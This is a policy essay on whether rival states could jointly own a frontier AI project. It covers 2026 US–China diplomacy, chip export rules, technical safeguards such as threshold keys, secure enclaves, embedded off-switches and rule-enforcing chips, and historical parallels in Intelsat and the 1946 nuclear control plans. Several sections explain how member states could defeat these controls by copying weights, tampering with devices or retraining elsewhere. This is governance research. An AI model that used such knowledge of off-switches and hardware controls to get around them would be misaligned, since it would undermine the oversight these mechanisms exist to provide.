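In September 2026 the two governments agreed to something much smaller. During Xi Jinping's state visit, the White House published a *Fact Sheet* (2026) on 25 September announcing a US–China Super Intelligence Dialogue to "exchange views on risks and benefits". The two countries also agreed to open a channel for reporting AI incidents. The text did not define "incident", as Stan (2026) noted in *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel*. Michael Kratsios, the president's chief science adviser, said that dialogue must not "drift toward global governance".

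In VOA's account, Paul Triolo, an analyst of Chinese technology policy, suggested that one government might use the channel to alert the other when an AI agent broke into websites or other online systems in either country. For that to work, each government would first have to make its own companies report serious incidents. The experts VOA interviewed did not expect the two sides to discuss technological cooperation, and VOA reported that Trump did not want to share the American lead.

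In a speech on 10 November, Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent said he expected the US and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release and for keeping human judgement in charge, according to The Straits Times' *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition* (2026). The agenda he set out did not include joint development. Sharing test methods could still be useful groundwork, because a joint laboratory would need common standards for deciding when a model was safe to use.

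Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen on 19 November. Bessent said the next day that they had agreed to keep humans involved in military decisions that use AI, but no written statement included this, as VOA reported in *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*. China's foreign ministry said only that AI should stay under human control, without mentioning limits on military systems, according to Centrum.cz's *O životě a smrti nesmí rozhodovat algoritmus*. In November 2024, Xi and President Biden had similarly agreed that people must decide whether to use nuclear weapons.

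On 20 November Trump announced that he and Xi would set up "joint guardrails", a change from his earlier argument that regulation would help China. He gave no details, according to KJZZ's *Trump touts meeting with Xi and Putin but offers few results* (2026). He has continued to oppose "anything to control or stifle" AI, and said he would accept reasonable rules only if they did not destroy "trillions of dollars of value". The two leaders were due to meet again in December, at the G20 summit in Miami.

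Pressure to slow down has also come from inside the industry. On 22 November Alexandr Wang, Meta's chief AI officer, wrote that it was hard to imagine people keeping control of an AI a thousand times smarter than they are, and that researchers would have to leave the "default path". Yassamin Ansari, a Democratic member of Congress, shared his essay and called for a pause in advanced AI development and a ban on superintelligence. Neither called for joint ownership with China. But warnings from the people building the systems could raise a government's estimate of r, and in the calculation above, a higher r is what would make a confident leader willing to share.

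### Export controls

American law currently works against sharing. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) restricts exports of advanced chips to companies with headquarters or parent companies in China. The best chip they can buy under licence is Nvidia's H200, which Bessent described as second-tier, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*. On 15 November, four days before the Shenzhen meeting, BIS (2026) announced a further rule on computing power that Chinese companies rent in other countries. Bessent's Treasury wrote the rule with the National Security Council.

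Suppliers now need a licence if they know that their chips will give such companies remote access to more computing power than about 750 Nvidia H100 or H200 chips provide, according to The Vanguard USA's *BIS Rule Targets Remote Access to US AI Chips Abroad* (2026). That limit is less than a thousandth of the American total that Abecassis and colleagues counted in October 2025. The rule also applies when a data centre uses that access to train or supply models for Chinese companies, according to Jones Day's *United States Imposes License Requirements On Remote Access To Significant Computing Power* (2026). A laboratory like Goldstein and Salib's "OpenSeek" would probably need licences for the chips in its Chinese data centres, and for machines in a third country that trained the Chinese version of its model.

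The new rule may be open to legal challenge. WilmerHale pointed out in *US Government Restricts Remote Access To Advanced AI Chips* (2026) that BIS used to advise that renting out computing power was not an export, and that BIS had supported a bill to extend its authority. The limits on shipping chips to China would remain even if a court struck the rule down.

A president who wanted a joint laboratory could presumably order the licences or rewrite the rules, so this part of the barrier might fall quickly. But a later president could withdraw the licences just as easily, leaving China dependent on machines it could no longer legally use. Congress could make an exemption more durable, but it has tended to restrict cooperation with China, as it did in space with the Wolf Amendment.

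Even an allied project would conflict with current US policy. MacAskill's plan would put half of the project's compute in founding countries other than the United States. On 20 November Trump said his government would not allow American companies to build data centres abroad, and announced penalties for those that tried.

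## Can the system be built so that no member can run it alone?

Cryptographers already know how to lock stored model weights so that they open only when several states act together. Protecting the weights while the model is running is much harder, because chips normally need readable weights to run it, and every chip is on some state's territory. No existing device deals with all four ways a member could abuse a joint system: opening the stored weights without permission, using the running system for something its partners have not approved, copying the weights to its own machines, or training an equivalent model elsewhere.

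### Splitting the key

To protect a finished model in storage, the project would encrypt the weights, making them useless without the key. The encrypted file may run to terabytes, but the key is a single number about 80 digits long. With a threshold key, the project splits that number into shares, and a set number of holders must combine theirs to recover it. The standard method, which the cryptographer Adi Shamir published in 1979, uses the fact that it takes two points to determine a straight line.

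Suppose the key is 7, and any two of three members should be able to recover it. The arithmetic is modulo 11, which works like a clock with the hours 0 to 10, so 13 becomes 2. The project picks a random slope, here 3, and uses the line 7 + 3x, whose value at x = 0 is the key. The first member receives the line's value at x = 1, which is 10. The second receives the value at x = 2, which is 13 and becomes 2. The third receives the value at x = 3, which is 16 and becomes 5. The project then destroys its own record of the line.

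When the first two members combine their shares, they see the line fall by 8 in one step, from 10 to 2. One step back from the first point, it is at 10 + 8 = 18, which is 7 on this clock. The second and third members see the line rise by 3 in one step, from 2 to 5, so two steps back from the second point it is at 2 − 6 = −4, which is also 7. The first and third members see it change from 10 to 5 over two steps. That change is −5, or 6 on this clock, which makes 3 per step, so one step back from the first point the line is at 10 − 3 = 7.

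On its own, the first member knows only that the line passes through 10 at x = 1. If the key were 0, the slope would be 10, and if the key were 4, the slope would be 6. Every possible key fits exactly one slope, and all the slopes were equally likely, so the share reveals nothing about the key, however much computing power or intelligence the member has.

A higher threshold needs a curve with more random terms. Forethought's plan requires six of nine founders to agree to decrypt, which would need five random terms. The method works for a model of any size because the key is equally short for all of them.

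Some machine has to create a threshold key before it is split, and some machine has to reassemble it. Whoever controls either machine could keep a copy of the whole key, which would make the split useless. The weights are also readable on the training machines until someone encrypts them. A threshold key controls only first access to a stored model, so members who want to control its later use also need a say over the machine that decrypts it.

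### Secure hardware

Many modern processors contain a trusted execution environment, a sealed area whose contents even the machine's owner should not be able to read. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* describes the version on Nvidia's H100 chip. The manufacturer fuses secret keys into each chip. At start-up, the chip checks that its firmware carries the right signature and can then issue a signed report on its state.

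In a joint project, the holders could release their key shares only after checking that report. A data centre would load software that all the members had inspected, and its chips would send the report to each holder. Holders who recognised the software would reply with their shares, encrypted so that only those chips could read them. The chips would assemble the key, decrypt the weights inside the sealed area and lose both when the power went off. The software could also log every request, block any export of the weights and request new shares each day. The members would then share control over each use of the model, and copying the weights would be much harder.

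Secure hardware slows the model down very little. *Trusted Model Environment for Private Semantic Computations* (2026) finds that the work of producing such proofs grows only in proportion to the length of the input and output, and that running the model is still the largest part of the work. *Confidential LLM Inference* (2025), which tested several kinds of secure hardware on a model with 7 billion weights, calls secure hardware the only practical way to protect a language model in use.

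Frontier training spreads one job over thousands of chips, but *Hardware-Level Governance* reports that secure environments on AI chips did not yet cover work shared between several chips. That assessment comes from an April 2025 report, and Nvidia had already suggested by then that its next generation of chips would remove the limit.

The members would also have to trust the chip maker, because its keys authenticate every report. If the project ran on Nvidia chips, China would be relying on a company under American jurisdiction. Researchers have repeatedly found flaws in SGX, Intel's secure environment for ordinary processors, so members could not assume that a design they approved this year would still be secure in five years.

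### Computing on split data

Members can use a model without any machine ever holding its weights in readable form. Suppose the 7 in the example is a weight that the model has to multiply by 2. The first two members double their own shares, 10 and 2, to get 9 and 4 on the clock, and neither learns the weight. When they combine the results, the line falls by 5 from 9 to 4, so one step before the 9 it is at 14, which is twice 7 (and 3 on the clock).

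A language model mostly multiplies and adds, but between those steps it applies nonlinear functions. To compute these, the members have to exchange many messages or use slow approximations. As a result, functions that take very little time on an ordinary computer take up most of the running time.

*A Graph-Based Analysis of Comparability, Scale, and Attribution in Private Transformer Inference* (Das, Azad and Saxena, 2026) reviews 62 systems of this kind, including some that compute directly on encrypted data. The largest model that anyone had run with full protection grew from 0.34 billion parameters in 2022 to 13 billion in 2024 and has not grown since, while public models have passed a trillion. The paper also projects the overhead of existing methods on larger models. For comparison, an ordinary server produces a token (a word or part of a word) from a 70-billion-parameter model in tens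 of milliseconds.

| Method | Time per token, 70 billion parameters | Time per token, 405 billion parameters |
|---|---|---|
| Two parties, with a trusted third party preparing the keys | 2 minutes | 6 minutes |
| Three parties, each holding shares | 27 minutes | 2.6 hours |
| Two parties, with some steps on encrypted data | 2.3 hours | 13 hours |
| Encrypted data throughout, one request at a time | 4 hours | 23 hours |

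Even with the fastest method, the smaller model would take about 16 hours to produce a 500-token answer. That excludes the 1.4 terabytes of preparatory key material that the third party would have to supply. These are projections, but the delay is so long that a large error would not matter. Das and colleagues looked only at running finished models, and training one takes far more computation.

Of the 62 systems, 55 also assume that the parties follow the protocol and only try to learn what they can from the messages. Only four account for parties that break the rules, which rival governments would have to plan for. For now, split computation could protect small, valuable calculations, such as those that create or combine keys, but not a frontier model in daily use.

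### Data centres in several states

A host state controls the power supply, the roads and the police around a data centre, so its partners could not physically stop it from taking over the building. *Safety Features for a Centralized AGI Project* (2025) cites a RAND report which found that, without government help, companies may be unable to keep determined states from stealing model weights. In a joint project, the weights also need protection from the governments best placed to give that help.

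Spreading the data centres among member states limits how much compute any one host can seize. Suppose the United States and China each hosted half of the project, with a usable copy of the model at every site. If one seized its half, each would have the model and half the machines, which is close to what Goldstein and Salib propose as the starting arrangement. The United States would still have its advantage in chips outside the project.

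Spreading out the sites does not prevent copying if each site holds the whole model. A more ambitious design would give each site only a part. *Hardware-Level Governance* notes that start-ups have trained models of up to 10 billion parameters across continents over ordinary internet connections. *Unextractable Protocol Models* (2026) adds a protection against participants who collect the parts over time. The system regularly makes random changes to the weights where the parts meet, so that parts collected at different times don't fit together, but the model as a whole behaves as before.

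Its tests on models with about a billion parameters found no loss of performance after 10,000 such changes, and negligible overhead. Reassembling a working model from mismatched parts would take about as much computation as training one from scratch. The method presumably fails if one participant controls most of the machines at once, so it would matter who owned the sites. Nobody has tried it on a model close to frontier scale.

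Members could also check that the chips stay where they should be. Signals cannot travel faster than light, so the time a chip takes to answer a trusted server limits how far away it can be. *Hardware-Level Governance* gives one estimate that a network of such servers would cost less than $1 million over several years. The check would reveal that someone had shipped chips to another country, but not that the host had replaced the guards at the site.

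### Off-switches

The crudest way to shut the system down is to cut power to the building. *Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (2025) notes that partners could confirm a shutdown from the site's power use, and recommends keeping other important computing out of the building so that nobody hesitates to cut the power. But partners abroad cannot cut it themselves, and the host can always restore it.

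A stop signal cannot reliably reach chips that someone has shielded or disconnected, so a remote switch has to make chips stop by default unless they keep receiving permission to run. *Embedded Off-Switches for AI Compute* (Petrie, 2025) proposes building thousands of small security circuits into each chip. Each circuit starts with an allowance of zero. A signed licence raises the allowance, every operation lowers it, and at zero the circuit stops an essential part of the chip from working. Ten thousand of these circuits would take up about half a per cent of the area of an H100.

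The holders of the signing key could split it, as in the example above, so that a chip would run only while enough governments kept renewing its licence. *Toward a Global Regime for Compute Governance* (2025) suggests delivering licences on physical media so that a data centre could stay off the internet. Petrie would make each licence last for days, so that a broken connection did not stop the chips.

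His design, however, is mainly meant to stop a private group with about $1 billion from secretly unlocking more than 10,000 chips. He calls a state that openly works on chips in its own possession the "ambitious" case. The switch also controls the chips but not the weights, so a member that copied the weights could run them on any other suitable machines it owned.

*Hardware-Level Governance* finds no working prototype of either an embedded off-switch or a system that lets several governments jointly approve a training run. It rates the switch as needing research and development, and joint approval as speculative. It estimates that controls built into chips would take 18 months to four years to develop, and that it would take another four years before enough of the new chips were in use. If work had started in late 2026, the controls would be in place between about 2032 and 2034.

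### Chips that enforce agreed rules

A licence only allows or forbids computing in general, but flexible hardware-enabled guarantees, or flexHEGs, would let members agree on what kind of computing the chips may do. *Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees for AI Compute* (Petrie, Aarne and colleagues, 2025), a series of reports for the British research funding agency ARIA, sets out the concept. Each AI chip would sit in a sealed enclosure with a second processor that monitored the chip's instructions and data. Breaking the seal would make the device erase its secrets. The second processor could cap the size of a training run or stop weights from moving to any machine outside the system.

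The companion report, *International Security Applications of Flexible Hardware-Enabled Guarantees* (2025) by Aarne and Petrie, explains how rival states might trust such a device. They would be deeply suspicious of it, because some people believe that the US National Security Agency deliberately weakened two American encryption standards. The states could design the device together and justify every choice to one another. Alternatively, they could pass all data through two processors, one from each bloc, and lock the device if the outputs differed.

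Inspectors would also take finished devices apart. If they examined one in every thousand, and somebody had tampered with a thousand devices, they would have a 63 per cent chance of finding at least one. With ten tampered devices, the chance would be only 1 per cent. Random inspection could therefore work quite well against training a forbidden model, which takes a great many chips. But Aarne and Petrie warn that one compromised device might be enough to copy the weights, so the machines that handle the joint model would need far closer checks than the rest.

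*Hardware-Level Governance* argues that no device will withstand every attack by a state, so states should aim for devices that reveal tampering, as nuclear inspection does. This makes sense for a limit on training, because a state that cheats still needs months to finish training after its partners notice. It is much less reassuring for protecting model weights, because partners who learn of a copy cannot undo it.

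| Means | What it can control | Whom members must trust | Evidence at scale |
|---|---|---|---|
| Threshold key | First access to stored weights | Whoever creates and recombines the key | Works for any size of model |
| Secure hardware | Each use; copying | The chip maker | On sale; tests on 7 billion parameters |
| Computing on split data | First access; each use; copying | The other parties not to collude, and usually to follow the protocol | 13 billion parameters, very slowly |
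| Model in changing parts | Copying by one participant | The other sites not to pool their parts | About 1 billion parameters |
| Data centres in several states | How much compute one host can seize | Each host, for its own site | Training across continents at 10 billion parameters |
| Expiring licences | Each use, on chips that carry the switch | Chip makers and the licence signers | No prototype |
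| Rule-enforcing chips | Each use; copying; retraining on the same chips | Designers, factories and inspectors | No prototype |

### Seizure and veto

All these arrangements must set how many members have to agree to run the system. If n members hold shares and any k of them can run it together, then any n − k + 1 of them can stop it by refusing. Raising k therefore makes it harder for a group to seize the system but easier for a group to block it.

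With only two members, either both must agree to run the system, in which case each can shut it down, or each can run it alone. Adding a neutral third party and requiring any two of the three to agree would prevent any single state from running or blocking the system. But the third party could then join one rival to lock out the other, so the United States and China would have to find a state that both trusted not to do this.

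Aarne and Petrie expect major powers to insist on a veto over changes to the rules, since otherwise the rest could combine against them. They propose letting each set of rules expire after, say, three months. New rules would need every major power's consent, but a majority could extend the old ones. A single major power could then block new rules but could not stop the machines. With three major powers, however, any two could still refuse an extension and make demands of the third. Frozen rules would also become outdated quickly if AI kept improving.

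A more dangerous failure would be for one member to secretly free its own chips from the rules and then block any change to those rules. The honest members would be stuck with restrictions that no longer bound their rival. Aarne and Petrie think that even the possibility of this might lead key states to reject the agreement. Using chips that only report what they have done, and leaving enforcement to governments, would avoid this problem, because each side could drop its own restraint as soon as it caught the other cheating.

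Many governments may also refuse to let foreigners switch off computers that their hospitals and armed forces depend on. *Hardware-Level Governance* treats this as a political objection that better engineering cannot remove, and notes that nobody has worked out in detail how to divide the authority among several states. Nobody has settled what should happen when a government with a share of the key fails to respond, either.

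### Building again without the key

A member that cannot run the joint model alone may still be able to train another one. It would need enough compute, which the United States has and most other members would not, and it would need to know how the project trained its model, which the project's staff could tell it. A member could also use the joint system's answers to help train its own model, unless the project restricted ordinary use so tightly that membership lost much of its value.

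Rule-enforcing chips could stop a member from running the system alone only if they made up nearly all the world's advanced compute. When the first of them went on sale, almost every existing AI chip would lack the controls. Members would have to register or retire those old chips and monitor the factories that made new ones. Meanwhile, better training methods would make the remaining old chips more useful.

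A lock that only slows a defector down would still be worth having, because a gradual power shift is less likely to lead to war than a sudden one. If a defector had to spend a year retraining, its partners would have that year to notice, bargain or restart their own programmes, whereas they might have only a few days if it could copy the weights and run them on its own chips.

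## What did Intelsat show about sharing ownership with a dominant member?

Intelsat was the organisation that owned the first global network of communications satellites. In its early years an American company ran the satellites, American rockets launched them, and the United States held more than half of the votes. Its partners had only some voting rules and a promise that they could renegotiate the terms later, with no split keys or off-switches. The United States kept that promise and gave up its majority. How much this should reassure a rival in AI depends on why the United States did so.

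### An American system with foreign owners

The United States could have built Intelsat's satellite network alone, according to Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025). European governments considered threatening to build a rival but realised they lacked the technology. The most likely alternative was a private network owned by the telephone company AT&T, which would mainly have served rich countries. President Kennedy wanted a quick success in the space race and a system that would also reach the developing world.

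The Communications Satellite Act of 1962 created COMSAT, a private company, to build a global satellite system with other countries. Telecommunications carriers held half of its shares and the public held the rest, and the president appointed three of its 15 directors. Several senators filibustered the bill for much of that summer. In the COMSAT History Project's *Interview with Abbott Washburn* (1985), Washburn, who later led the American delegation in the Intelsat talks, recalled that these senators wanted the United States to keep the technology and lease circuits to other countries.

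American officials did not expect their advantage to last. In a February 1964 position paper, printed in the State Department's *Energy, Diplomacy, and Global Issues*, they wrote that their bargaining power might be "at its peak" while they had a monopoly on rockets and satellite technology. They thought European governments would demand assurances about the permanent organisation in return for letting COMSAT manage a temporary one. The interim agreements of August 1964 struck roughly that bargain.

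Members paid for the system and owned the satellites in proportion to their shares. COMSAT managed the work under a committee of members and hired private firms to design and build the equipment. When bids matched on quality, price and delivery, it had to spread the contracts among members' industries roughly in line with their shares. But few foreign bids met this condition. COMSAT and Intelsat could call on American aerospace and defence firms such as Boeing, Lockheed, TRW and Hughes (Pelton, 2025). By the early 1970s Intelsat was spending 92 per cent of its money in the United States, which had supplied about 52 per cent of its capital.

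Every member could use the inventions and technical data from these contracts without paying royalties, but only to make equipment for Intelsat's system. The rule did not cover rockets, so members could learn how to build satellites while still depending on the United States to launch them. A leading state might similarly share an AI model but keep most of the chips.

### What the partners could block

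Members voted in proportion to their shares. Forethought puts the American share at 60.1 per cent, but the annex to the treaty, in the UK Foreign Office's *Agreement establishing Interim Arrangements for a Global Commercial Communications Satellite System* (1966), gives it as 61.0. The European members together had 30.5 per cent, Canada 3.75, Australia 2.75 and Japan 2.0. When new countries joined, existing shares would shrink in proportion, but the newcomers together could hold no more than 17 per cent. The American share could therefore fall no lower than 61 × 0.83, or about 50.6 per cent, close to the 50.5 that Forethought gives. If it had started at 60.1, it could have fallen just below half.

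A simple majority decided ordinary matters, so the United States could win those votes alone, provided that other members with at least 8.5 points attended the meeting. On fourteen important matters, the votes in favour had to exceed the largest member's vote by at least 12.5 points. These matters included the type of satellite, budgets, large contracts, launches, charges to users and the terms on which new members joined. To pass any of them, the United States needed the support of other members with at least 12.5 points. The other members held only 39 points in all, so they could not pass any of them without the United States.

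For some of these matters, the margin fell from 12.5 points to 8.5 if the committee had not agreed within 60 days.

| Members voting with the United States | Their combined votes | Enough at first (12.5)? | Enough after 60 days (8.5)? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Canada and Australia | 6.5 | No | No |
| Canada, Australia and Japan | 8.5 | No | Yes |
| Those three and Italy | 10.7 | No | Yes |
| Those three, Italy and Switzerland | 12.7 | Yes | Yes |
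| Those three and France | 14.6 | Yes | Yes |

If the Europeans voted together, they could block an important decision even when every other member sided with the United States. But the block would fail if Britain, France or West Germany changed sides, or if Italy and Switzerland both did.

The lower margin of 8.5 points applied only to choosing, paying for and launching the satellites of the first two phases, up to basic global coverage. Canada, Australia and Japan together held exactly 8.5 points, so with their support the United States could overrule the Europeans on these matters after a two-month delay. On charges, admissions and all later satellites, the European veto had no time limit.

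The veto weakened as Intelsat grew, however, because the margins the United States needed beyond its own votes stayed at 12.5 and 8.5 while the founders' shares shrank. Once newcomers with seats on the committee held about 4.4 per cent of the votes, the United States could reach 12.5 with their support and that of Canada, Australia and Japan. The fall in the American share suggests that newcomers held nearly 15 per cent by the early 1970s. A partner in a joint AI project would have to watch for the same effect, because a share large enough to block decisions at the founding may not be large enough after new members join.

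The committee rarely used these powers openly. Forethought reports that the committee made most decisions unanimously, so members probably settled their disputes before voting, knowing who could block what.

### Why the United States gave up its majority

The interim agreement required the committee to recommend permanent arrangements by January 1969, and the United States to call a conference within three months of that report. It set some principles for the permanent arrangements, such as giving every member a chance to help determine general policy, but did not oblige the United States to accept a smaller vote. The committee could consider making the interim terms permanent, and those terms stayed in force until new ones replaced them, so the United States could have kept its majority by prolonging the negotiations.

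The talks took 27 months. In 1970, Japan and Australia proposed the compromise that broke the deadlock, and the new agreements took effect in February 1973. They capped each member at 40 per cent of the votes, however much it used the system. They also created an assembly in which each government had one vote. COMSAT kept running the satellites under a six-year contract, and by 1979 Intelsat's own staff had taken over management.

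Washburn's explanation was that COMSAT's managers could see the company would lose its majority anyway, and that they could trade it for a slow handover and some lasting goodwill. Shares depended on use, and American use of the system was rising more slowly than the rest of the world's. Intelsat also grew from 69 members to 79 during the talks. COMSAT's chairman disagreed and, in Washburn's telling, took the outcome almost as a personal defeat. Washburn had negotiated the deal, so he had some reason to make it sound wise when he described it 14 years later. But the 1964 position paper supports his main point, since American officials already expected their bargaining power to weaken.

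The United States also kept control of launches. The White House's *NSAM 338* (1965) stated that the country backed a single global satellite system and "may decline to make available space technology". European governments wanted regional satellites of their own but had no rocket ready to launch them. In January 1971, a few months before the conference finished, the senior diplomat U. Alexis Johnson wrote to COMSAT's president, in *Letter From the Under Secretary of State for Political Affairs (Johnson)*, that Washington would promise to launch a European regional satellite only if two-thirds of Intelsat's assembly found that it would do the system no significant economic harm. He saw "only the remotest possibility" of such a vote if the United States objected.

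The United States was therefore giving up formal votes while keeping a veto over satellite launches, which Europe could not yet carry out itself. That leverage also gave Europe a reason to build its own rockets. *Memorandum From Secretary of State Rogers to President Nixon* reported in 1971 that the Europeans would abandon their own rocket only in return for assured launches. They went on to develop the Ariane rocket, which by this century was launching many of Intelsat's satellites.

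In Fearon's and Powell's models, the United States was the declining power inside Intelsat. It made its promise when its lead was greatest and kept it after that lead began to shrink. Intelsat is therefore weak evidence about whether a state would keep a promise after growing stronger. Forethought acknowledges that the United States might be less willing to trade away later influence if it expected its dominance to grow.

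### The rival stayed outside

Intelsat was a bargain among allies and friendly states. The United States had suggested talks to the Soviet Union several times before Moscow agreed in February 1964. Abram Chayes, the State Department's legal adviser, recommended holding them in June, because by then negotiations with the Europeans would be far enough along to make the risks of Soviet participation "minimal". In Geneva, Soviet delegates objected that the plan based American majority control on telephone traffic. The Americans replied that the country that had pioneered the technology would inevitably have the most influence in the early years.

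As a latecomer, the Soviet Union could have had at most part of the 17 per cent set aside for new members. It stayed out and in 1971 launched its own system, Intersputnik, which remained small. By 1985, according to Washburn, the Soviet Union was also using Intelsat's satellites without being a member. A rival could buy the service and accept having no vote, because relying on Intelsat for some telephone calls and television pictures did not make its security depend on the United States.

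### Members went around it

Intelsat's members gradually built alternatives to it, though nobody seized it. The United States entered the 1969 talks wanting a single global system but had to accept regional ones. Under the permanent agreements, any government planning a separate system had to submit its plans to Intelsat, whose assembly would judge whether the system would cause significant economic harm. The negotiators argued for a long time about penalties for ignoring such a judgement but agreed on none.

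The United States, a founder that had wanted a single system, later used this freedom itself. In August 1985, Congress declared that American policy was "to foster and support" Intelsat's network, in a provision reprinted in the US Code (2004). By September, the Federal Communications Commission had approved private American satellite systems that would compete with it. Washburn pointed out that the United States could go ahead even if Intelsat's 110 members found these systems harmful, though it would be "thumbing its nose" at nearly every other country.

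He expected undersea fibre-optic cables to do more damage. The government had barred the private satellite systems from connecting to the public telephone network, partly to protect Intelsat, but cable operators faced no such limit. Intelsat had already met competition from domestic satellites in the 1970s and regional ones in the 1980s, and in the 1990s it lost much of its telephone traffic to cables, as he had expected. Its rules made this worse for its most commercially important members. It had to charge everyone the same, so when competition forced it to cut prices in rich countries, it had to cut them in poor countries too. Rich members lost interest in supporting it, and with the Cold War over, the United States had less need to impress developing countries.

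Intelsat became a private company in July 2001, and the satellite operator SES bought it in July 2025, according to the encyclopedia article *Intelsat*. Through a small intergovernmental body, ITSO, governments still oversee the company's duty to serve every country without discrimination. But ITSO relies on the company to fund that oversight in good faith, and ITSO (2026) reports concerns in recent years that the money is not enough.

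A joint AI project could lose its members just as gradually if it had no penalties for breaking its limits on outside training, and the damage would go beyond lost revenue.

### What a takeover would have been worth

COMSAT ran the satellites, so the United States was well placed to take them over, but it would have gained very little. A satellite telephone call needs a ground station at each end, and other countries owned the stations abroad. Their governments also had a say in which radio frequencies satellites could use, because an international body allocated these with one vote per country. Members could also have used undersea cables, as NASA did for Apollo 11's communications when the Atlantic satellite failed in 1969. A member shut out of Intelsat would have paid more for its calls but would have been no more vulnerable to invasion.

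Members also kept military satellite use largely out of the shared system. In 1964 the Pentagon explored sharing COMSAT's satellites, a plan that could have given it about half of their capacity. European governments called this a "political non-starter", and Sweden and Austria reportedly said they could not join a system half reserved for the American military. President Johnson's telecommunications adviser warned that the plan would make American talk of a peaceful global system look hypocritical. Military forces eventually set up their own classified networks. Separating military from civilian uses would be much harder with frontier AI, because a model that is good at writing software may also be good at finding ways to attack it.

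Forethought accepts that AI would matter more militarily than satellites and suggests limiting full membership to close allies, which again leaves out the rival. The allies that control the chip supply would have more bargaining power than Europe had in 1964, but only until the United States could make enough advanced chips at home or had bought all it needed.

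## What did joint ownership of nuclear technology show?

Nuclear technology was far more dangerous than Intelsat's satellites, which would have given little military power to a country that took them over. In 1946 the United States, then the only country with atomic bombs, proposed that an international body own and run the riskiest parts of the field. The Soviet Union rejected the plan. European governments later jointly owned nuclear materials and enrichment plants, in one case with Iran as a partner, which provides some evidence of how joint ownership worked in practice.

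### The case against relying on inspection

In January 1946 the State Department set up a committee under Dean Acheson, its second most senior official, to study how to control atomic energy. The committee gave the work to five consultants: the physicist Robert Oppenheimer, three company executives and David Lilienthal, who ran a government power agency. They wrote what is now called the Acheson–Lilienthal report.

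Barnard, Oppenheimer and colleagues (1946), in *A Report on the International Control of Atomic Energy*, first tried to design a system in which countries would develop atomic energy themselves and promise not to make bombs, and international inspectors would check that they kept the promise. After some weeks the consultants agreed unanimously that this would fail.

Their main reason was rivalry between nations. Much of the work needed for a power station is also needed for a bomb, so each country that developed atomic energy would alarm its rivals, and its own suspicion that they were cheating would give it a reason to cheat. Inspectors would have to judge each country's intentions, which would be very intrusive. One plant for enriching uranium (raising its share of the type that splits easily) might need 300 inspectors, who would question staff of every rank and track where scientists worked.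 Inspectors would also have to understand the technology as well as the people they were checking, but few good scientists would want a job policing others. If a country found a new way to enrich uranium, the inspectors might not know what to look for.

The consultants therefore proposed an Atomic Development Authority, which would own the world's uranium and thorium, run the plants that could make bomb material and do all research on atomic explosives. Countries and companies could do the rest under licence, including medical research and some power generation. They would use "denatured" fuel, which the Authority had treated to make it hard to turn into a weapon. If atomic power grew into a large industry, the Authority would own about half of it.

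Under this plan, inspectors would no longer need to prove what a mine or plant was for. If only the Authority could mine uranium, anyone else who opened a mine would be breaking the rules, which the consultants called a "red light". Because the Authority would also do research, it could attract good scientists and would be among the first to learn of new dangers.

In hindsight, the consultants seem to have been too pessimistic about inspection. Since 1970 the Non-Proliferation Treaty has relied on international inspectors to check nationally owned plants, and few countries have built bombs in that time. But the treaty let the existing nuclear powers keep their bombs, so it is much better evidence about stopping newcomers than about persuading two leading rivals to disarm together, which was the problem in 1946.

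The plan that Hausenloy and colleagues proposed for AI uses the same reasoning as the Authority, since any large training run outside their single facility would be a violation whatever its purpose. It would be harder to enforce because advanced chips have many legitimate uses, and from the outside a data centre training a forbidden model may look much like one serving customers. Uranium had few non-nuclear uses in 1946, and the consultants knew of no other natural material that could sustain a chain reaction.

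Zaidi and Dafoe's *International Control of Powerful Technology* (2021), which draws lessons for AI from this period, points to another difference. Once a state can retaliate after any nuclear attack, more weapons add little to its security, whereas Zaidi and Dafoe see no obvious point at which more capable AI would stop being useful. A state that can already retaliate might therefore have little reason to seize another plant, but it could still want a better AI system.

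### Plants in several countries

The consultants did not expect the Authority to be able to defend its plants, because a United Nations guard could be little more than a token against the host state's army. They proposed spreading the plants and stocks of material among countries, so that if one country seized those on its territory, the others could use those on theirs. The Authority would also keep its stocks small and, where possible, denatured, which would lengthen the time a country would need to build a bomb after a seizure.

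Bernard Baruch, whom President Truman chose to negotiate for the United States, estimated in the speech published as *The Baruch Plan* (1946) that another country might need several years to make a bomb from scratch. If it seized one of the Authority's plants, it might need 12 months, or much less if it had prepared in secret.

Suppose a state seizes its plant and its partners take over theirs one month later. If everyone needs 12 months to build a bomb, the first state is only a month ahead. If secret preparations cut its time to six months, it has a bomb in month 6, seven months before its partners have theirs in month 13. Baruch presumed that nobody would start a war with a single bomb, but in seven months a state might make several.

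Spreading the plants would therefore do less to protect members against a government that had planned the seizure well in advance, and it would protect only the countries that had plants. The United Nations commission that discussed the American plan thought the location of plants and stocks was too important to leave to the Authority, so its second report proposed that the treaty itself set the principles for where they would go. A joint AI project would have to settle the location of its data centres at the start for the same reason. However, it would have much less time to respond to a seizure, because a member that could copy the weights might be running them within days.

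### Who would give up what first

The consultants planned the change in stages. The Authority would first survey and take control of the world's uranium and thorium supplies, then move on to production plants, and finally to research into explosives. The United States would reveal what it knew as each stage required. Acheson's committee estimated that the information needed for the first talks might save a well-equipped country one of the five years it would otherwise need to build a bomb.

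The plan did not require the United States to stop making bombs when the Authority began work. American plants and stocks would stay where they were for much of the transition, and the consultants assured readers that if the effort collapsed, the United States would be "in a favorable position". They expected the American monopoly to fade within five to 20 years anyway.

Baruch kept this order when he presented the plan to the United Nations on 14 June 1946, but he accepted "managerial control or ownership" where the consultants had wanted ownership, and he added penalties for violations such as seizing a plant. The permanent members of the Security Council would not be able to use their vetoes to escape punishment. Five days later Andrei Gromyko, the Soviet delegate, proposed almost the opposite order.

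| | American plan | Soviet proposal |
|---|---|---|
| First | An international Authority takes control of uranium and thorium | A treaty bans the making and use of atomic bombs |
| Next | The Authority takes over dangerous plants, and the United States shares its knowledge in stages | States destroy existing bombs within three months |
| Last | Once control works, bomb production stops and states dispose of existing bombs | States set up a system of supervision and control |
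| Veto over punishment | None | Kept |

Each government wanted the other to take the irreversible step first. On the American schedule, the Soviet Union would have opened its territory to foreign geologists and given up its uranium while the United States still had bombs. The United States would have disarmed only after judging that control was working. On the Soviet schedule, the United States would have destroyed its bombs before anyone could check whether the Soviet Union was building its own.

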